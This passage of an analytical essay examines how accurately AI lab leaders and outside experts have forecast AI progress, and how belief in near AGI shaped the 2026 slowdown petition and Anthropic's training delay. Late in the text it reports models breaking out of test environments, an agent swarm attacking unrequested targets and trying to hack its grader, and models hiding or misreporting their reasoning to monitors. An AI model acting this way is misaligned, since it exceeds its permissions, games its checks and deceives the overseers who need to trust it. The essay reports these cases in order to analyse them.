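Amodei made his forecast on March 10, 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations. He added that within 12 months AI might be "writing essentially all of the code", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) presented the forecast as a warning about software developers' jobs. Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

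When the six months ran out, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that he had missed. The Information put the question to Anthropic's own model, Claude, whose answer began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)". In October 2025 the AI safety group Redwood Research considered the most charitable reading, that Amodei had meant only Anthropic's code. Its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that even this was probably false, although Amodei had recently said something close to it in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. By early 2026, a few months after the deadline, Anthropic put the figure for the code behind Claude at over 90 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*.

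He was further off about everyone else. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. The share must have started below half, so most projects showed no sign of a coding agent in late 2025. A busy minority could still have produced most of the code, and programmers could have pasted some from chatbots, but it is hard to believe that AI was writing 90 percent of it. That figure was easier to believe by March 2026. The Daring Fireball blogger had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but now thought AI might well be writing 90 percent of new lines.

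Lines of code are also a poor measure of work. Suppose an engineer spends 40 percent of her week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and talking to people. If AI writes 90 percent of her code, she gets back 36 percent of her week, which is a big change but does not make her redundant.

Private evidence should have helped more with this forecast than with almost any other. Amodei was forecasting a few months ahead about his own company's product, and the company's engineers were among its heaviest users. He was right about the direction and eventual size of the change, but he expected it too soon.

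### An intern by September

In a livestream in October 2025, Altman hedged his forecast about research, calling an intern-level assistant "plausible" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" plausible by March 2028 (Chen 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Altman repeated the announcement at a developer conference on September 29 (Constantin 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

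Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and took the measurements itself. The measurements still show a large change in how OpenAI's researchers work. By mid-August their agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay.

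They give less support to the part about tasks lasting a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A system that often needs help with a day's work probably needs more help with three days' work. The definition allows for human direction, so OpenAI can fairly say it met its goal, but a stricter judge might have required less human help. Altman had only called the goal plausible, so he deserves less credit than if he had firmly predicted it.

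Willison (2026) noticed how much OpenAI was writing about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and thought the idea was "their new AGI". If so, the company's future forecasts may be easier to check, since an automated researcher is easier to define than AGI.

### Forecasts of AGI itself

Legg has held his view since at least the end of 2011, when he wrote on his blog that his forecast for human-level AGI was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. A log-normal distribution has one peak and, in this case, a long tail of late dates. Fitted to his two numbers, it gives a 47 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028.

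In October 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 50 percent chance by 2028. His old curve implies almost the same figure for someone who has reached the end of 2023 without AGI:

(60 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 47 percent

On the same curve, someone who reaches the end of 2026 without AGI should put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at only about 25 percent. Legg could reasonably keep his even odds only if the past three years had shown him that AI was moving faster than he expected in 2011, and he would then be making a new forecast with the same date.

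Altman's January 2025 claim was about how to build AGI. Events could refute it only slowly, for example if OpenAI's approach stalled and a rival's different one succeeded. In the same essay, he made a forecast that is easier to check, that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Companies did begin using coding agents that year, but Altman did not say how much change would count as material.

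Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", made in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, still has a few months to run. Anthropic used the term roughly as Amodei did, to mean a model better than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Models met that standard in mathematics in 2026, when they settled problems that people had failed to solve for generations. But the forecast covers most fields, and the evidence is much weaker for work that a computer can't check. If nothing changes by the spring of 2027, a fair judge would probably call the forecast partly met.

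### What outsiders expected

In a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT was released, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its report on the tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions could be scored. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the results that AI later achieved.

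| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models produced all four of these results, so it is fairer to say that both groups made one big mistake than four separate ones. The superforecasters' mistake was larger. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500.

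The same people overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and greatly overestimated how much carbon would be captured, so a general suspicion of new technology does not explain their forecast. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

AI researchers at large were no better at forecasting. In a 2022 survey, they expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* uses this forecast to show that the field has been too pessimistic. It says the leaders of AI companies have been the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

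However, forecasting better than people who expected little progress is an easy test. In early 2022, Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI a year earlier, gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has never worked at a frontier lab, gave it at least a 16 percent chance, and his forecast was closer to the outcome.

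A larger comparison uses a survey from around the start of 2025, in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, answered questions about the year ahead. They already expected fast progress, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the results with the survey's organizers.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
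|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
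| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting values while the survey was running, to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath.)

Respondents were mostly right about benchmarks but wrong about revenue and public concern. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were among the people most enthusiastic about AI. An outdated starting figure explains only part of that error. Many respondents had in mind growth of up to three times, and tripling the true rate at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, still gives only $19.2 billion. They also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did.

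People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected them later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. This matters because insiders often cite their good record of predicting benchmark scores as a reason to trust their date for AGI. Two people can use the same trend line to predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation to take much longer. They disagree more about whether high scores mean AGI is close than about how fast the scores will rise.

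A correct benchmark forecast therefore supports the method of extending trends. It supports a date for AGI only if the benchmark resembles the work AGI would have to do, and most benchmarks don't. RE-Bench, for example, has clean problems with quick feedback, while a real AI lab has millions of lines of code and experiments that run for weeks.

### A panel that stuck to the old trend

The LEAP panel's forecast of AI time horizons went out of date while its members were still filling in the survey. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them for the longest time horizon at 80 percent success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On May 8 METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude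 Mythos, with more than seven months of the year left.

The size of the error suggests how the experts went wrong. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days over the whole record but every 131 days since 2023. (These rates are for 50 percent success, but METR finds very similar trends at 80 percent.) From the survey's start to the end of the year is 255 days, and the two rates give quite different answers:

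- 1.5 hours × 2^(255/196) = 3.7 hours
- 1.5 hours × 2^(255/131) = 5.8 hours

The experts' figure of 3.4 hours is slightly below what the slower rate implies. They seem to have treated three years of faster progress as temporary.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and now works at METR, was similarly surprised. In January her median forecast for the best 50 percent horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a range from about 15 to 40. Weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at around 12 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Her original forecast has held up fairly well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, gives horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. METR had switched to a harder set of tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

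### Where things stood in late 2026

The November report contains evidence for both sides. The doubling time was 3.6 months, shorter than either of METR's January estimates. But METR also added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

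Statisticians and hobbyists have rechecked METR's time horizons, and the trend has held up better than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every treatment of the uncertainty in how long tasks take people, but that a systematic error in those times could make any one horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early progress on METR's chart may have been easier than it looks.

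A more serious objection is that the forecasts overstate how well AI handles work that nobody designed as a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations of METR's chart gave time horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long for both companies. METR itself warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs, and that its human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

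Yet on another measure, progress has been faster than *AI 2027* forecast. METR examined Anthropic from the inside and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, and Mowshowitz puts it several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Outsiders can't check METR's finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If both findings are right, AI has sped up research a good deal, but people still have to break the work into short pieces for it.

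Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics did the most to change his mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 one reached gold at the mathematical olympiad, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel wrote this a week before the news about the Riemann hypothesis became public.

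The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI proves theorems but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this but replies that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does, a claim that AI's results in mathematics can't support. He argues that a lab mostly wants to know which changes make training cheaper or a model smarter, and that it can try thousands of them and measure the results. That is plausible for small experiments but less clear for choices that take months and a lot of expensive computing to test. The models METR evaluated also did worst when they had to decide what was worth measuring.

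In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls it naive to expect GPT-6 to automate every white-collar job, because models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job. The date he forecasts depends on automated research giving them those abilities.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will set off an explosion of progress in the next three years using roughly the computers and data the labs already have. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, while Kokotajlo quit his job at OpenAI in 2024, so the current lab employee is the one forecasting slower progress, which critics of the labs might not expect.

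### Insiders against outsiders who expected as much

Nobody has run a fair comparison, in which lab staff and equally optimistic outsiders answer the same questions on the same day. The scattered results available show no clear lead for insiders. Insiders easily beat the superforecasters of 2022, but Yudkowsky, Cotra and hundreds of survey respondents also did well, using public information to predict rapid progress. Cotra finished third of the 421. Amodei had every advantage of an insider but predicted progress in code too early. OpenAI hit its target for an intern, but it chose the goal, worked toward it and judged the result itself, which is different from the forecasting outsiders have to do.

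Insiders may still have been better at forecasting on questions they never answered in public. An employee who saw Q* in 2023 could have forecast the development of reasoning models very well, but publishing that forecast would have broken a confidentiality agreement. The published record, which is the only one outsiders can use, therefore probably understates what the best-informed insiders knew.

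Some insiders have revised their dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked a group of people who had published at least two precise forecasts. During 2025, Amodei, Kokotajlo and several outside forecasters moved their dates later, and only one person in the group moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their dates moved them earlier. People who held the belief as an article of faith would have had little reason to push their dates back in 2025, because those dates had not yet arrived.

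They did all move together, though, as one would expect if they were reacting to the same models, to one another, or to both. FutureSearch's author, who moved with the rest, saw this as a problem, because a good forecaster who could guess which way their next revision would go would already have made it.

Outsiders have sometimes been more open about their missed forecasts than the chief executives. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought models might reach an 8-hour horizon by the summer of 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes the actual progress and how far it fell short of that very fast scenario. Amodei responded to his own missed forecast by pointing to the code at Anthropic, though most listeners had understood him to be making a broader claim.

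*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. Erdil's estimate implies roughly 5 percent a year for a broadly similar event. If it happens within the year, a listener who had trusted both men equally should trust Christiano's view nearly seven times as much as Erdil's (33 / 5). If it doesn't, the listener should favor Erdil's view, but only by about 1.4 to 1 (95 / 67). If the labs slow down, its absence wouldn't favor Erdil at all, because Christiano's forecast applies only if they don't.

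## How the belief shapes judgments of benefit and catastrophe

People at the labs care when AGI will arrive because they expect it to do enormous good, enormous harm, or both. Someone who gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving this decade, and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it does, puts the risk of an AGI disaster this decade at 2 percent (0.2 × 0.1). If she raises the first figure to 80 percent after seeing a new model, that risk rises to 8 percent, and the chance that AGI arrives and goes well rises from 18 to 72 percent. She becomes both more hopeful and more afraid, even though she has learned nothing about whether AGI is safe.

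Whether she should want AGI at all is a separate matter. Call the chance that AGI comes *p*, the chance of disaster if it comes *d*, the benefit if it goes well *B* and the loss in a disaster *L*. Compared with a decade without AGI, the expected value is:

*p* × [(1 − *d*) × *B* − *d* × *L*]

A higher *p* makes the result more positive or more negative but can't change its sign. The result is positive only if *d* is below *B* / (*B* + *L*). If she thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as success would be good, she should want AGI when the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. The table uses the same weights for three people who differ on the chance of disaster, with success counted as 100 units.

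| Chance of disaster if AGI comes | Value if AGI has a 20% chance this decade | Value if AGI has an 80% chance this decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +16 | +64 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −40 | −160 |

The optimist and the pessimist's disagreement about safety matters more if both think AGI is near. They are 56 units apart if both think AGI is unlikely this decade, and 224 units apart if both think it is likely.

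In practice *p* and *d* may not be independent. A person who thinks safety research needs time will probably raise her estimate of the danger as AGI gets closer. If *d* rises from 10 to 20 percent while *p* rises from 20 to 80 percent, her risk this decade rises eightfold, to 16 percent. If she had previously expected AGI in the 2040s, some of that increase is risk she would have faced later anyway.

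### What they hope for

Amodei made the fullest case for the benefits of AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He repeated it in September 2026 at the start of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he asks the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, greatly speed up economic growth and help revive democracy. He has a personal reason to think the timing of cures matters, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

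Altman's essays are shorter and more optimistic. In *The Intelligence Age* he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and that achievements like fixing the climate and founding a space colony would eventually become commonplace. But in a blog post in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His emphasis has since moved from the threat to the benefits.

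Whether great hopes for AGI justify hurrying depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year, and if AGI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. A disaster that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion. On those figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million / 8 billion). Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent on safety, could reduce the risk greatly. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1 percent would see the same delay as allowing 30 million deaths a year for very little reduction in risk.

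### What they fear

Amodei has written more about danger as his predicted date for powerful AI has approached. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

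Insiders also estimate the probability of catastrophe. Amodei said in September 2025 that things had a 25 percent chance of going "really, really badly". A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

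These figures are hard to compare because things could go really badly without anyone dying, and because Amodei named no deadline. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade in which AI might not become powerful enough to kill everyone. If he thought the chance of such AI arriving in that decade was 80 percent, his estimate of the danger if it did arrive would be above 12.5 percent (10 / 80). If he thought the chance was 30 percent, his estimate of the danger would be above 33 percent. A reader who knows only his overall figure can't tell whether he is worried mostly because he thinks such AI is near or mostly because he thinks it would be hard to control.

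### Whether a distant date goes with less worry

People who think AGI is far away presumably worry less about what it might do soon. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

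| Average agreement, 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field found a strong correlation between how far away experts thought AGI was and their other beliefs. He sorted their views into two outlooks. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own and a working off switch. Others saw it as an agent that might resist control, and they worried more about catastrophe.

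The safety researchers fit the expected pattern, because they were the least likely to dismiss AGI as distant and the most worried. People in industry fit it less well, because they were a little less inclined than academics to think AGI too far off to worry about, but more inclined to think the risks overstated. That would make sense if many of them expected AGI fairly soon and thought it would be a tool. However, the averages come from only 14 people in industry and 7 safety researchers, and the gaps between industry and academia are small enough to be chance.

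The statement about distance also combines a claim about when AGI will arrive with a judgment about whether to worry. Someone who expects harmless AGI in 2028 should disagree with it, and so should someone who expects AGI in 2060 but is already worried. Respondents seem to have read it in different ways. Since 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42 percent agreed with the statement about distance, at least 19 percent agreed with both (77 + 42 − 100). The survey's separate question about timelines asked when people *should* build AGI, not when respondents expected it.

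Field suspects that many skeptics of AI risk haven't encountered the arguments for it. Only 15 percent of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI as it becomes more capable) thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people already worried about AI have more reason to learn such terms. When Field gave respondents short readings on AI risk, their answers hardly changed. About 10 percent of the people he emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship program he belonged to.

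### "It is coming anyway"

In a May 2015 email later released in court filings, Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men helped found OpenAI seven months later, and in 2021 several of its staff left to build AI more carefully at Anthropic.

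The argument that it is better to build AGI than to leave it to others needs four premises:

- Others will build AGI at about the same time even if we don't.
- We would build it more safely than they would.
- We have a reasonable chance of getting there first, or of making the others more careful.
- Our taking part won't make the race so much faster or more reckless that it cancels out the benefit.

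All four could be true. Suppose a careless lab working alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster with AGI. A careful lab with a 10 percent chance then joins the race, and each lab is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk falls to 15 percent. But if competition leads both labs to cut their testing short, and this raises each one's risk by a third, the overall risk returns to 20 percent. If competition raises their risks by more than a third, the careful lab has made a disaster more likely by joining.

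The argument is most convincing when there are many capable competitors, because one more adds little to the pressure. It is weaker when three or four companies lead the field and each watches the others' releases. The last two premises are also in some tension, because a lab big enough to raise everyone's safety standards can probably speed everyone up too, and one too small to affect the pace may be too small to do much good.

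Anthropic's answer is what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this is supposed to work. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

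*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. Mowshowitz believes that even the best practices are still nowhere near good enough, which would mean the harm from the first race outweighs the benefit of the second. He also suspects that some recruits cite a practice as their reason for joining because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what attracts talent.

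Each lab can easily believe that it is the safest builder of AGI, but the belief is hard to check, and at most one lab can be right. According to *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026), the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said the company was racing to be first because it believed it was the only responsible lab.

A shared belief that the race can't be stopped can also help keep it going. Two labs might each assign a value of 4 to both slowing down, 3 to racing while the other slows down, 2 to both racing, and 0 to slowing down while the other races. Both would then prefer to slow down together. But a lab that gives its rival a probability *q* of slowing down expects 4*q* from slowing down and 2 + *q* from racing, so it should slow down only if *q* is above two thirds. If both think a race is inevitable, both will race, and each will see the other's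 behavior as proof that it was right.

In that situation, the labs mainly need good reason to trust each other's intentions. If racing ahead of a slower rival were instead worth 5 to each lab, each would do better by racing, no matter what it expected the other to do. Trust would then be useless without a way to check and enforce an agreement. Much of the dispute over slowing down is about which of these situations the labs are in, and whether China is in the same one.

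The belief that AGI is near can do harm by making treaties seem too slow to be worth pursuing. It can also make treaties seem urgent, as it did for many lab employees in 2026.

Amodei treats the arrival of powerful AI as more or less fixed, but he thinks careful choices can reduce the danger, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". Dave Karpf thinks the arrival is also a choice. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks new technologies follow the money and that regulation can change where the money is. But Amodei's case for building AI doesn't rest on inevitability alone. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", and someone who thinks a halt is undesirable, because the benefits are large and safety is achievable, has a reason to build AI even if everyone could agree to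 stop.

### From the petition to the training delay

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement about slowing AI development. By July 28 it had more than 1,100 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later reached 1,171. The signers warned that companies close to automating AI research might soon make AI that people could not understand or control. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

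Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. In the game above, a public list of names could help because each signer can see who else would prefer to slow down.

The list is a poor measure of how many people think AGI is near. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, began her comment, "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", so she could sign without being sure it was true. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in 2026 and OpenAI already had over 3,000 a year earlier, so even if every signer had worked at one of the two, they would have been about a fifth of the combined staff.

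That same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The case that most worried Amodei involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

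Stanciuc stresses that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. Coxon thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), a newsletter that relies on other outlets' reporting, says Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. It also says his colleagues had begun to use "crunch time" and "endgame" in ordinary conversation.

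Several of those colleagues backed him in public. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent in reply to the resignation, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hopkins names a second supporter, Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei, the chief executive, as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

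Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that weekend. He said he had changed his mind about the pace because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, when it began helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on unchecked progress, and finally seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favorably.

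Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He wrote that trying to solve alignment with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Extra time became valuable once there were models worth studying. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down late, but a company that follows it must recognize the right moment while it is ahead in a race.

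Researchers had gained some power over their employers by the autumn because the best of them are hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also said they had helped push OpenAI toward supporting regulation. OpenAI told Curi that internal debate was good, but that its policy depended on what it saw in its technology. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

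The dispute then moved to whether the companies should release their newest models at all. On November 24, the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

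An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even when this was costly. Two dozen sources are good evidence of a serious dispute at the companies, but weaker evidence that "many" of several thousand employees share the doubt, because the sources were partly describing their colleagues' views.

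Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers it learns in training. According to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

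Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay need not slow the whole field by nearly as much, because the company's rivals can carry on. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so the group thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

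### The same forecast and different conclusions

Everyone in the table below expects extremely powerful AI soon. They still disagree about how dangerous it is and about what to do.

| Person | View of the danger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The right choices can make the risks "very small" | Keep building, but more slowly |
| Hubinger | More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and no plan yet | Stay at Anthropic and say so |
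| Coxon | No other human activity is as dangerous | Leave the industry and warn the public |
| Lifland | Only many years of slowdown would make the risk very small | Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then seek a deal with China |

Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree on the danger as well as the timing, yet Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. They probably differ on a premise of the inevitability argument, whether a worried researcher does more good inside a lab or outside it, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. Hubinger could think the risk is 12 percent if people like him stay and 13 percent if they all leave, while Coxon could accept the 12 percent but think it would be 11 percent if more people refused to take part.

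Alarm may also have spread among the staff the way enthusiasm can. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, so a worried group tends to become more worried. Coxon's colleagues endorsed him in public, where other colleagues could see it. The sources who spoke to Axios may have been reacting to the same few internal incidents, so their fears may not have been two dozen independent warnings. Employees who thought the alarm was exaggerated had little to gain from disputing a post that 100 million people had seen.

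Some of this fear, however, predated the resignation. In 2023, an Anthropic employee put the chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade at 20 percent, so the resignation may have exposed fears that people already had. The staff also had new evidence in 2026, some of it public, because models had broken into other companies' systems. To separate the effect of this evidence from fear spreading between colleagues, a survey could compare employees who had read the records of those incidents with employees who had only heard about them. If both groups were equally frightened, conversation would probably account for much of the fear.

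In 2026, the belief that AGI is near led some insiders at AI companies to sign a petition demanding a slowdown, although the companies' critics have often assumed that this belief makes insiders reckless. The companies made some concessions. Someone who thought AGI was fifty years away would have had little reason to sign.

### Critics of the whole debate

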